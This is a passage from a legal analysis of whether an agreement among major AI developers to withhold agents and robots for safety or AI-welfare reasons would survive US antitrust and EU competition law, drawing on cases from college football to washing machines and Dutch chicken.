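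The U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the plan violated Section 1. It said that such limits would ordinarily be illegal per se, but it declined to apply that rule to a sports league because some agreements between competitors are essential in this industry "if the product is to be available at all". Teams cannot play each other, for example, without agreeing on the size of the field and the number of players. The Court added that its decision not to apply the per se rule did not rest on the NCAA's nonprofit status, its history or any lack of judicial experience with such arrangements.

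Review under the rule of reason did little to help the NCAA. The Court called its plan a naked restriction, one that served no joint product, and said the NCAA had a heavy burden to justify it even without proof that the NCAA had market power, the ability to influence prices. The NCAA argued that televised games would hurt ticket sales at other games. The Court took this as a complaint that live football could not compete with televised football, and said the rule of reason does not allow a defense that competition itself is unreasonable.

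AI developers could hardly use the sports-league exception, because a company can build and sell an AI system without any rival's consent, whereas a football team needs an opponent. Courts are also reluctant to condemn an agreement outright when competitors create something together that none could offer alone. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to condemn outright a single license covering the works of thousands of composers, even though it carried a common price. The model agreement creates no joint product. A federal statute guarantees rule-of-reason review to qualifying research ventures, but Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the statute excludes agreements that restrict output.

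The developers' better argument is that no court has seen an agreement like theirs. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court said judges should condemn a type of restraint without full review only after "considerable experience" with it. Plaintiffs would answer that judges have plenty of experience with output restrictions and that only the industry is new. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts knew too little about health care to apply the per se rule. The Court replied that the rule does not need a new justification for every industry.

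It is less clear that leaving out a feature restricts output. If all carmakers agreed to stop selling convertibles, they might sell as many cars as before, so output would fall only if the court counted convertibles separately. Similarly, four developers could drop agents and keep every subscriber. Their agreement would lower the quality or variety of what they sell, and courts have applied the per se rule less consistently to such agreements. An agreement to leave out a robot that factories buy as a separate product is an easier case, because sales of the robot would fall to zero.

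### Earlier agreements to withhold a feature

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces air pollution from cars. TIME gave the example of a connection that feeds unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. The part cost buyers $5 to $10 and became standard on 1963 models. The government said the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

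The parties settled the civil suit in October 1969, so no court decided who was right. A grand jury had earlier investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement and refused to let several states, counties and cities join the case. Most of them wanted either a trial or an admission of liability that they could use in their own suits for treble damages. Unlike a judgment after trial, a settlement of this kind, called a consent decree, does not count as evidence of a violation in later damages suits.

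The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the decree, barred the companies from conspiring to limit the "development, manufacture, installation, distribution or sale" of pollution controls. It also barred them from agreeing to delay installation, but allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful.

The case shows that federal enforcers will treat an agreement to slow down a technology as a Section 1 violation, even if the technology has not reached customers and its buyers would get little of the benefit. Drivers gain almost nothing from cleaner exhaust on their own cars, since the benefit goes to everyone who breathes the air, but the government still sued over lost competition in developing the devices. AI developers would point out that the carmakers allegedly withheld protection from the public, whereas an AI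 agreement would withhold a danger. That difference would matter to a prosecutor deciding whether to sue, but the developers would still have agreed to stop competing in research. Because the case ended in a consent decree, it gives judges no ruling to follow on either point. The European Commission later brought its own car emissions case.

A dispute over the wheat in macaroni did lead to a ruling. The best macaroni products contain only durum wheat, and in 1961 American manufacturers expected a poor durum harvest. A milling company official had warned that using pure durum would lead to "astronomical prices". Members of the manufacturers' trade association, who made 70% of the country's macaroni products, resolved that mills should offer, and manufacturers should use, a blend of half durum and half other wheat. They had done the same from 1953 to 1956. Most manufacturers followed the resolution,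 and pure durum semolina almost disappeared from the domestic market.

In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1965), the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the FTC's finding that it was illegal per se for manufacturers to fix the composition of their product to hold down the price of wheat. The shortage of durum wheat was real, but it did not excuse them. American mills ground about 14 million bushels of durum for domestic use that season, some 9 million fewer than the year before, while another 21 million were exported or stayed in storage. The court also rejected the manufacturers' claim that their resolution on composition was only a suggestion.

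Developers that stop making agents and robots also buy less computing power and less of robotics engineers' time. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm saves $6 billion a year on research. If plaintiffs found messages in which the firms welcomed lower salaries or chip prices, they could cite *National Macaroni* to argue for the per se rule. Without such evidence, *National Macaroni* would help them much less. The FTC had said that it was not condemning all product standardization or every attempt to cope with scarcity, and the court repeated this in its opinion.

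The closest precedent is a dispute about dental x-rays. Insurers in Indiana wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists to send x-rays for review with their patients' claims. Some dentists saw the reviews as a threat to their independence and income. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send the x-rays. It had fewer than 100 members, but they were concentrated in a few places. In Anderson, where nearly all the dental specialists joined, insurers had to check claims in more expensive ways or stop checking them.

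In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the dentists' policy of withholding a service their customers wanted violated Section 1. The justices did not apply the per se rule. They considered the nature of the agreement and whether it had any benefit to competition, and they found none. The FTC did not have to define the market precisely or prove that the policy had made dental care more expensive.

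The Federation also argued that insurers who relied on x-rays might misjudge what treatment a patient needed. The Court said it could not accept a defense that assumed customers with more information will make dangerous choices. It also did not help the dentists that one of the Federation's founders had told colleagues in 1974 that they were "fighting an economic war" and that "the name of the game is money".

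This reasoning fits an agreement to leave out agents better than the other two precedents do. The dentists removed one feature from their service without changing their prices or the amount of dentistry they offered. A court that doubted whether dropping agents reduced output could skip that question and ask whether customers wanted agents, which sales records would show.

### Safety and social aims as a defense

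The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that engineers who did so would cut corners and people would get hurt. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defense as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good, so courts could not ask whether it was bad for a particular industry. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people if they are badly made, and the Court thought that an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute.

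Felstead doubts that courts would treat an AI pause any differently. Developers who say that competition pushes them to release agents too early are making the same argument as the engineers, about a different product. They may have better evidence, but the Court held in the engineers' case that a judge may not weigh that kind of evidence at all.

A worthy cause did not help the defendants in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* either. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would give their clients the better representation the Constitution entitles them to. The Supreme Court applied the per se rule and held that the social justifications did not make the boycott lawful. In an earlier case, the First Amendment had protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white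 merchants to demand equal rights. The Court distinguished that case because the lawyers were sellers who stood to gain financially from their own boycott.

Developers whose agreement costs them money would have a weak argument that they resemble the Mississippi residents more than the lawyers, because the residents were customers seeking political change, while the developers would be competitors restricting their own market. A court would also have to work out whether the agreement cost them money, which depends on how buyers respond.

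The U.S. Supreme Court considered social aims again in *Alston*. Athletes had challenged limits on the educational benefits that colleges could offer them, such as scholarships for graduate school. The NCAA replied that its members were schools pursuing higher education, a goal more important than commerce. The justices unanimously refused to make an exception for such goals and said that an industry wanting an exemption should ask Congress. Kirby and Weymouth report that before 1970 lawyers generally assumed that noncommercial activities were exempt from antitrust law, so the courts have become stricter on this point.

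A court can still consider safety when it benefits competition. For example, if buyers cannot tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one, they may distrust both, and a common safety test could help the better product win customers. But such a test informs buyers and leaves the choice to them, whereas the model agreement removes that choice.

### Rulings more open to other values

Some lower courts have been more sympathetic to social aims. For decades, the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met to compare financial aid for students admitted to more than one of them. They gave aid only to students who needed it and agreed on how much each student's family should pay. The Justice Department sued them for fixing prices. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and lost after an abbreviated review.

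In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), MIT argued that the agreement stopped the universities from spending their aid on bidding for the most sought-after students, and so left more for those in need. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia ordered a fuller hearing on whether this gave poorer students a wider choice of universities and improved the education on offer by making the student body more diverse. The parties settled before the hearing took place.

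*Brown* suggests that developers would have to present a moral aim as a benefit to buyers, such as more choice or a better product. But the universities were charities that did not appear to be seeking profit from the arrangement, and they could argue that it brought in students who would not otherwise have attended. The model agreement would bring in new buyers only if people had been avoiding AI because of the features it leaves out. The decision also does not bind judges in California, where the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their suit.

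*Wilk v. American Medical Association* went further. The association had told doctors that it was unethical to work with chiropractors, whom it considered unscientific, and several chiropractors sued. In 1983, the Seventh Circuit allowed what became known as the patient-care defense. The association could escape liability if it proved four things:

- It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of patients.
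- The concern was objectively reasonable.
- The concern was the main motive for the boycott.
- Nothing less restrictive of competition would have met the concern adequately.

The association failed this test. After a second trial, a judge found in 1987 that its concern was genuine, but that it had not shown that the concern was reasonable throughout the boycott or that a less restrictive method, such as a public information campaign, would have been inadequate. The Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in 1990.

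Many AI developers have written about the danger for years, so they could probably prove genuine concern more easily than the doctors could. But the Seventh Circuit limited the defense to a doctor's responsibility for his or her own patients, and developers worry mainly about the wider public. The court said that a general concern for public health and safety, however sincere and well informed, would not justify restricting competition.

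Felstead nevertheless sees some merit in arguing that advanced AI is different in kind. The harm could be catastrophic, and most of it would fall on people who neither bought nor sold the AI. The economic case for competition assumes that buyers bear most of the costs of what they choose. If an AI agent would save a company $1 million a year but expose the rest of the world to a small risk of disaster, the company would have a strong financial reason to buy it. Its willingness to pay is therefore poor evidence that the agent should be on sale. Economists call the risk to others an external cost, and competition does not reduce it.

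The engineers' case also involved external costs. When a badly designed bridge collapses, most of the dead had no part in the contract between the engineer and the client. The remaining differences are the scale of the harm, the chance that it cannot be undone, and the fact that bridges are subject to building codes. These are good reasons for a legislature to act. A judge might also use them to justify applying the rule of reason to the developers' agreement, but at the second step of that test the developers would still need to show a benefit to competition.

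Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses that begin when an AI model fails a safety evaluation. The model agreement would have a weaker case for leniency because it bans safe agents as well as dangerous ones for five years.

A court would also worry that the safety reasons for an agreement were a pretext. Singh, writing on the competition-policy site ProMarket in 2026, examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to a model it considered too dangerous to release. Singh accepted that the security risks were undeniable but recalled that OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model as possibly too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms OpenAI feared did not follow when the model came out. Singh wanted the government to check whether the security reasons for restricting output were warranted. Ordinary judges are badly placed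 to do that, because they would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, using evidence that comes mostly from the defendants.

### The welfare of AI systems as a benefit to competition

Some people would leave agency and embodiment out of AI to avoid creating beings that might suffer or deserve rights. This concern would almost certainly fail as a direct defense. In *Board of Regents*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the Sherman Act as a law for the welfare of consumers. An AI system is not a consumer, and its suffering, if it can suffer, is not an effect on competition. A judge would classify the concern as a social aim, like the NCAA's concern for education.

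The developers could instead argue that leaving the features out makes a better product. Some customers may want an assistant that is plainly a tool, so that they can delete it without wondering whether they have done something wrong. *Board of Regents* gives this argument some support. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that college football had a distinct character, which depended on requiring players to be unpaid and to attend classes. It thought colleges could preserve that character only "by mutual agreement", because a college that adopted such rules alone would soon lose to teams that did not.

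An unpaid team loses to professionals, but a developer that sells tools doesn't have this problem, because a simple assistant works just as well when a rival starts selling agents. The developer loses only the customers who would prefer an agent, and antitrust law protects their preference. The model agreement would also remove a kind of AI from most of the market, while the college rules added a kind of football to a market that already had professional leagues.

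The developers also could not escape review by defining the omission as part of their product. In *Alston*, the NCAA argued that amateurism was part of its product and that the trial judge should not redesign it. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a party cannot "relabel a restraint as a product feature" to escape review. The trial judge had found that the NCAA never defined amateurism consistently and adopted its pay limits without studying what consumers wanted. To make a stronger case than the NCAA did, developers would need market research showing that customers care about the moral status of AI, preferably conducted before they signed the agreement.

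An argument from consumer trust is more promising, because one company's conduct can damage the whole industry's reputation. Suppose each of the two firms in the earlier example sells $30 billion of AI a year. If both drop agents and robots, each loses $8 billion in sales to customers who wanted those products but gains $9 billion from people who had refused to use AI while any large developer sold them, so each firm's sales rise to $31 billion. The firms could then say that their agreement enlarged the market, a benefit that courts recognize. Neither firm could have done this alone, because the new customers were reacting to the industry as a whole.

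The numbers are invented, and the second one would be very hard to prove. The model agreement also doesn't cover developers with 20% of sales, and if they keep selling agents, the wary customers may stay away. Plaintiffs would also propose a less restrictive alternative, such as an independent label for AI systems that lack the disputed features. The label might attract many of the same people without taking agents away from other customers.

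American egg producers have made a similar argument in court, based on the welfare of hens. Their trade association ran a certification program that required more cage space per bird, so each building held fewer birds. Buyers alleged that the program was part of a scheme to reduce the supply of eggs and raise the price. In *In re Processed Egg Products* (2020), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the rule of reason applied to the program and upheld a jury's verdict for the defendants. In 2023 a Chicago jury found against several egg producers and their association on similar claims by Kraft and other food companies.

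The program avoided the per se rule because, on its face, it set conditions for producing eggs rather than an agreement to sell fewer of them. A standard for how developers should build and treat agents would also set conditions for production, so it might avoid the per se rule too, but a promise to sell no agents would not. The Chicago verdict shows that companies that adopt a welfare standard can still lose when jurors believe its purpose was to limit supply.

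### The model agreement under each test

The model agreement would affect products on sale now and products still planned. Businesses already pay for agents that continue office work after the user logs off, and the four developers would have to withdraw them. If one developer also planned to launch a household robot next year, nobody could buy it until the agreement's five years were over.

A judge could well apply the per se rule to the agreement on the office agent. Four competitors with 80% of sales have promised in writing not to sell something that customers are buying, and the promise does not support a joint product. According to the 2025 Felstead paper, there is a considerable risk of per se treatment even for a pause that ends once developers have met safety thresholds, and the model agreement has no such condition. The developers' best hope would be to persuade the judge that they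 had changed the features of a subscription rather than cut its supply. That would be harder if they sold the agent separately.

The household robot is a less certain case. The carmakers' decree covered the development and sale of new devices, so the Justice Department has treated this kind of agreement as unlawful before. But the companies consented to that decree, and a court deciding the question afresh would have no sales to compare. A judge who took seriously the need for "considerable experience" might decline to condemn the agreement without a fuller hearing. Plaintiffs would answer that a promise not to sell is the same whether or not sales have begun, and that competitors could easily evade the rule if they were allowed to agree to drop a product the month before its launch.

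Under quick-look review, the developers would probably lose the case over the office agent. Their sales records prove that customers wanted it, just as the insurers' requests proved demand for the x-rays. The developers would therefore have to immediately show how the agreement benefits competition, and safety in general does not count as such a benefit. For the robot, plaintiffs would have to prove demand in some other way. The FTC faced a similar problem in the dentists' case and showed that insurers in other states had little trouble getting x-rays. If a developer outside the agreement launched a household robot that sold well, plaintiffs could use those sales as evidence. If nobody launched one, the judge would probably want a full study of the market.

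Under the full rule of reason, plaintiffs would begin with the developers' share of sales. In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a group of moving companies with at most 6% of their market. If the group had cut its services, competitors could have replaced them by growing about 6%. The four AI developers have 80% of sales, so the remaining companies would have to grow to five times their size to replace everything the four withdrew. They might manage it before the five years were up, particularly in software. The developers could then argue that their agreement had done customers little harm, but this legal defense would be strongest if the agreement had failed at its purpose of keeping agents off the market.

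The first step also puts sincere developers at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, each firm loses $8 billion in sales when buyers care a lot about the missing features, but only $3 billion when buyers have nowhere else to go. The firms that lose $8 billion sign for safety and the others sign for profit, so the safety agreement causes a more visible drop in output. Plaintiffs challenging the profit-driven agreement would have to show that customers were paying almost the same for a worse product, which is harder than pointing to a large drop in output.

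Many plaintiffs suing over the robot would fail at this first step. They would need internal plans showing that the developer meant to launch it, and some reason to believe it would have worked and sold. The developer could reply that it might have canceled the robot anyway. The developer's forecasts would probably be the best evidence for both sides.

If plaintiffs got past the first step, the developers would have to prove that customers trusted or used AI more because of the agreement. If they did, plaintiffs would then argue that the agreement was too broad, and the model agreement is very vulnerable to that argument. The developers would not have to show that they had found the least restrictive wording possible, because the trial judge in *Alston* struck down only rules that were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". But they would have to explain why a fear of AI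 that designs its own successor requires them to stop selling software that moves a robotic arm in a factory.

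## How European Union competition law would treat the same agreement

In Europe, firms that restrict competition can defend their agreement under Article 101(3) by showing that it does enough good to make up for the harm. American courts refuse to consider this defense. Appliance makers and Dutch supermarkets have both tried it for agreements to withdraw a product for a public purpose, but only the appliance makers succeeded. The four developers would need the defense only if their agreement fell under the prohibition in Article 101(1), but the European Commission would have little trouble showing that it did.

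### Object and effect

An agreement can break Article 101(1) by its object or by its effect. A restriction by object is harmful enough by nature that a competition authority does not have to prove an actual effect on the market. For other agreements, the authority has to compare the market with what it would have been without the agreement and show that competition suffered appreciably. In *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), a case about fees for French bank cards, the EU's Court of Justice reserved the object category for coordination that reveals "a sufficient degree of harm". To decide whether an agreement meets that standard, judges have to consider its content, aims, and economic and legal context.

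The category resembles the American per se rule, but firms whose agreements fall into it can still ask for an exemption under Article 101(3), which they rarely get.

An agreement can restrict competition by object even if the parties had a good motive. Irish beef processors had far more capacity than they needed, and the largest of them planned to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter. Firms that stayed in business would pay others to close. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the Court held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the processors only wanted to rescue an industry in crisis. They could raise that aim only under Article 101(3). The Court would probably treat AI developers who said they wanted to end a dangerous race the same way.

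As in the United States, the developers could argue that nobody has experience with agreements like theirs. The argument is weaker in Europe because Article 101(1) itself mentions agreements that limit technical development. The Commission relied on those words in a case about diesel cars.

### Two car cases

Carmakers can remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills and clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it takes up space. At regular technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes, how far a car should travel between refills, and an estimate of the average car's AdBlue consumption. Each company could therefore be confident that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, according to CleanTechnica's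 *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, a reprint of the Commission's press release.

In July 2021 the Commission found that the companies had restricted competition by object. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million (OCCRP, *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations*, 2021). The Commission had reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on technical development, without any price fixing or customer sharing. AI developers could not count on the same reduction now that the Commission has set the precedent.

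No law required the carmakers to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the emission standards demanded, just as no law requires developers to sell agents. The Commission objected that the companies had stopped competing to do better than the standards, and it did not decide whether the cars met them.

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had told the Commission about the cartel. If one of the four AI developers changed its mind about the model agreement, it could likewise give the Commission the contract and the inspection reports and ask for immunity, leaving the other three to face the fines.

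The Commission did not object to everything the carmakers had discussed. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the head of its competition department, lists eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. Several of them left each company free to do more or to do something else:

- The carmakers had developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue together, but each set it up for its own models.
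- They had focused their joint work on liquid systems, but each could still develop and sell other exhaust-cleaning technology.
- They had written joint specifications for parts, but these set only minimum quality requirements.

Drivers benefited from a standard filler neck that fits every bottle and pump, and common quality standards let AdBlue producers make one product for all the cars. The department also doubted that customers chose a car by how it warned them to refill the tank. It accepted talks about building a supply network if the companies shared only anonymous, combined data on demand. It also accepted a common position on future emissions laws if the companies did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market. The letter is the department's own view, not a Commission decision, so it did not establish that these talks were lawful.

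An AI industry format for reporting accidents would resemble the carmakers' common standard for the filler neck. An agreement not to sell AI agents looks much more like their agreement on tank sizes, but it goes further, because the carmakers never agreed to stop fitting the emissions-cleaning technology.

In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association about €458 million. The companies had agreed not to pay dismantlers for taking old cars, and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material a new one contained. The advertising restriction made it harder for buyers to compare cars on recycling and gave the companies less reason to exceed the legal minimum. A similar problem could arise if AI developers agreed not to advertise a product as more autonomous than its rivals. Every product could stay on sale, but customers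 would lose information that they might use to choose between them.

### The four conditions for an exemption

Firms that rely on Article 101(3) have to prove that their agreement meets all of these conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
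4. It does not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The most encouraging precedent for developers is the Commission's *CECED* decision (1999). CECED was the European association of appliance makers. Members with more than 90% of washing machine sales between them agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models, mainly those with energy labels from D to G. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because it reduced customers' choice and could raise prices, but granted it an exemption until the end of 2001.

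The agreement counted as technical and economic progress because the remaining machines did the same job with less electricity. Customers would recover the higher purchase price from lower bills within nine to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they washed and what they paid for power. The Commission also estimated that the benefit to society from reduced power station pollution would be more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It thought this benefit alone would give consumers a fair share, even if individual buyers gained nothing. It doubted that information campaigns or eco-labels would have achieved as much, so it accepted the restriction as indispensable. The manufacturers still competed on price, brand and performance.

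Neither the size of the group nor the removal of a product from sale was therefore an obstacle. But buyers of efficient washing machines could still wash their clothes, whereas a business that loses its office agent has to pay a person to do the work or leave it undone. A lower electricity bill will not make up for that loss.

### Chickens and AI welfare

The motive in the Dutch "Chicken of Tomorrow" case was closer to the moral motive for leaving features out of AI. Poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed that by 2020 supermarkets would replace ordinary chicken with meat from slower-growing birds kept in somewhat better conditions. Shoppers would no longer be able to buy the cheapest chicken in supermarkets.

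The Dutch competition authority, ACM, asked consumers what they would pay for the improvements. In an analysis published in January 2015, it found that they would pay an extra €0.82 per kilo, while the improvements would cost an extra €1.46, so the agreement did not give consumers a fair share of the benefit. ACM also doubted that the restriction was necessary, because shoppers could already buy chicken raised to higher welfare standards. In 2020, ACM found that supermarkets had gone beyond the planned standards without the agreement.

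For AI, the same calculation might start with 100 people who each pay €20 a month for a service that includes agents. Thirty of them use the agents, which are worth €15 a month to each of them, so dropping the agents costs the group €450 a month. The developer passes on some of its savings by cutting the monthly price by €1, which returns €100 to the group. The net cost is €350 a month, or €3.50 per subscriber. Forty of the 100 subscribers worry that agents might have moral status, and each would pay €5 a month to know that the developers no longer sell them. That comes to €200 a month, or €2 per subscriber.

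| | Chicken, per kilo | AI, per subscriber per month (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What consumers would pay for the change | €0.82 | €2.00 |
| What the change costs them | €1.46 | €3.50 |
| Shortfall | €0.64 | €1.50 |

If 70 subscribers shared the worry instead of 40, the agreement would break even. Developers could try to show this with a survey, but people often overstate what they would pay. It is also hard to put a price on sparing a machine that may feel nothing. Subscribers' answers would depend heavily on how the survey explained the science of consciousness.

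This method counts the welfare of chickens only to the extent that shoppers care about it, and it would treat the welfare of AI systems the same way. Article 101(3) requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, and neither chickens nor AI systems are consumers. People who think that an AI system could have interests of its own will find this a strange way to decide the question.

ACM's point about necessity would also count against the model agreement. Subscribers who object to agents could buy a plain assistant, just as shoppers could buy better chicken. The developers could fairly reply that these subscribers don't want anyone to sell agents, and that buying a plain assistant wouldn't stop other companies from selling them. But the agreement wouldn't stop them all either while developers with 20% of sales stay outside it.

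### Benefits to people outside the market

Safety is easier to value than AI welfare because people would benefit from it, but most of those people may not subscribe to an AI service. In its Guidelines on agreements between competitors, the European Commission (2023) accepts three kinds of consumer benefit from a sustainability agreement. Buyers may get a better or cheaper product. They may be willing to pay for an effect on others, as some Dutch shoppers were. They may also share in a collective benefit that reaches a wider group, provided that the buyers substantially overlap with that group or form part of it. For example, a driver who buys cleaner fuel also breathes the cleaner air. The firms have to show how much of the collective benefit goes to buyers in the market concerned, and that this share makes up for the harm to them.

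This is stricter than the reasoning in *CECED*, and the difference could decide a case about AI. Suppose that 45 million of the EU's roughly 450 million people subscribe to the four services, and that each loses a net €3.50 a month. Together they lose about €1.9 billion a year. Suppose also that the agreement lowers the risk of a disaster by an amount worth €10 billion a year, spread evenly over the population. If a judge counted the benefit to society as a whole, as the Commission did for washing machines, the agreement would easily pass. Under the Guidelines it would fail, because only the subscribers' share of the benefit counts, and that share is €1 billion, less than they lose.

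The benefit is worth about €22 a year to each person, but each subscriber pays €42 for it. Recruiting more subscribers would not help, because their total loss would grow along with their share of the benefit. The two methods differed much less for washing machines because nearly every household buys one.

Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously kept to its traditional position in the Guidelines while accepting broader forms of benefit. Galli and Santoni (2026), in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*, compare member states' approaches, which range from a narrow environmental idea of sustainability to a broad one based on the public interest. These approaches also differ in how they treat benefits to society as a whole. Developers could not rely on the most generous country's approach, since they sell the same products in every member state.

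Proving that the benefit is worth €10 billion would be harder. The appliance makers could multiply kilowatt-hours by an estimate of the damage from each ton of pollution. Nobody has comparable figures for the loss of control over AI, and the developers would bear the burden of proof. If the 20% outside the agreement kept developing agents, an authority could also question how much the agreement had improved safety.

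### The soft safe harbor for sustainability standards

The Guidelines also offer a way to avoid the prohibition altogether. Competitors sometimes agree on a standard that their products must meet, and the Commission recognizes that such a standard may require them to phase out products that are not sustainable. It presumes that a sustainability standard is unlikely to harm competition appreciably if the standard meets six conditions:

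1. The process for developing it is transparent and open to all interested competitors.
2. Nobody forces firms that stay outside to comply.
3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard but remain free to go further.
4. They exchange only the sensitive commercial information that the standard requires.
5. Firms that did not take part can use the standard later on fair terms.
6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants together have no more than 20% of any market it affects.

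Lawyers call this a soft safe harbor. As the law firm Reed Smith explains, the Commission can still intervene against an agreement that meets all six conditions, and an agreement that fails to meet one may still be lawful after a full assessment.

The model agreement would fail the last condition. The developers have four times the permitted market share, and a service without agents is significantly worse for anyone who uses them. Conventus Law points out that a sustainability standard does more good if more of the industry joins, but broad participation will probably push the share above 20%. This is a serious problem for a renunciation, because four small developers with 18% of sales between them could use the market-share alternative, but the rest of the industry would keep selling agents and take their customers.

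The developers would also have to persuade the Commission that their agreement counts as a sustainability agreement. The Commission accepts a broad range of aims, which according to the law firm Slaughter and May covers economic, environmental and social development, including labor and human rights. Freshfields, another law firm, mentions living wages, healthy diets and animal welfare. An agreement to prevent AI from killing or disempowering people could plausibly count as protecting human rights and social development, although the Commission did not write the Guidelines with AI in mind.

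AI welfare is harder to fit into the list of aims. The list is open-ended, and its inclusion of animals shows that the beneficiaries need not be human. But Article 13 of the Treaty describes animals as sentient beings and tells the EU and its member states to pay full regard to their welfare in several areas of policy. No similar provision exists for AI, and experts disagree about whether an AI system can feel anything, so an official could easily find a reason to refuse.

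The safe harbor is unavailable to an agreement that restricts competition by object. The Commission's 2022 draft would have helped the developers. Berg (2022) reads it as excluding any agreement with a genuine sustainability aim from the object category, unless the firms were using it to cover up a cartel. Under the final text, however, the firms have to substantiate that sustainability is their main object, and this has to raise reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature. If it does, the authority has to examine the agreement's effects. This is the developers' best chance of escaping the object category, but documents in which they welcomed the saving on research would badly damage that chance.

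Farmers have a firmer right to cooperate on animal welfare. Article 210a of the EU's regulation on agricultural markets exempts agreements by producers to apply a standard higher than the law requires, and Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *New EU antitrust regime for agricultural cooperation* (2023) lists animal health and welfare among the permitted aims. The restrictions must still be indispensable, so the Chicken of Tomorrow would not automatically qualify. AI developers have no equivalent exemption.

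Developers also could not use the block exemptions, which protect whole categories of agreement. Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues (2023), in *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules*, describe the exemptions for joint research and for specialization. In one type of specialization agreement, a firm stops making a product and buys it from its partner instead, so customers can still get it. Under the model agreement, none of the four developers would supply agents or robots.

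### Public-interest rules outside Article 101(3)

Some rules that restrict competition fall outside the prohibition because they serve a legitimate public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar association rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, since clients might have wanted both services from one firm. But the Court found no breach, because the bar could reasonably think the rule was necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their duty to avoid conflicts of interest.

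In the next important case, *Meca-Medina* (2006), two professional swimmers who had tested positive for a banned steroid argued that the Olympic anti-doping rules broke competition law. The Court asked whether the restriction was inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. The swimmers lost because fair sport requires some limit on doping and they had not shown that this one was excessive.

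Developers might want to present their promise as a professional rule of the same kind, a safety rule for people who build AI that reduces competition somewhat as a side effect. An American court would reject this defense under the engineers' case, so *Wouters* looks like an advantage of European law.

The Court limited that advantage in *European Superleague Company* (2023). FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required clubs to get their approval before joining a new competition and threatened to penalize those that did not. The Court held that *Wouters* does not apply to conduct that restricts competition by object, which can be justified only under Article 101(3). A month later, in *Em akaunt BG* (2024), the Court applied the same limit to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar.

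Under these rulings, if the model agreement restricts competition by object, the developers lose both the soft safe harbor and *Wouters*. Even if it does not, they would not closely resemble the bar or the Olympic movement, because each of those had an established role in supervising its members, while the developers are four companies regulating themselves by private contract. They would also have to show that their ban is proportionate, which is difficult because it is broad.

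### The likely outcome for the model agreement

The Commission would probably treat the model agreement as a restriction by object, because it treated the carmakers' agreement that way even though they agreed on much less.

The distinction between the office agent and the household robot would matter less than in an American rule-of-reason case, because the Commission would not have to estimate how many robots the developer would have sold. It would still have to show that the developers were at least potential competitors, which under *Generics (UK)* (2020) means they had real and concrete possibilities of entering the market. A working prototype and a launch date next year would be good evidence of those possibilities. A developer with no robotics staff could argue that it had given up nothing.

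The developers would then invoke Article 101(3). They could describe safer AI as technical progress, although that argument is awkward for an agreement to stop developing something. On the invented figures above, consumers would not receive a fair share of the benefit, whether the aim was welfare or safety. Better evidence could change that result more easily for safety than for welfare.

Even then, the agreement would probably be too broad to meet the third condition, and its breadth would also hurt it in an American court. The appliance makers withdrew machines that were measured to use too much electricity, whereas the developers would withdraw whole categories of capabilities without testing them.

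The agreement would also have to leave some competition in the market. The four developers would still compete on the price and quality of ordinary assistants, which might be enough if an authority treated all AI services as one market. If it treated agents as a separate market, only developers outside the agreement would still compete there.

### Asking in advance

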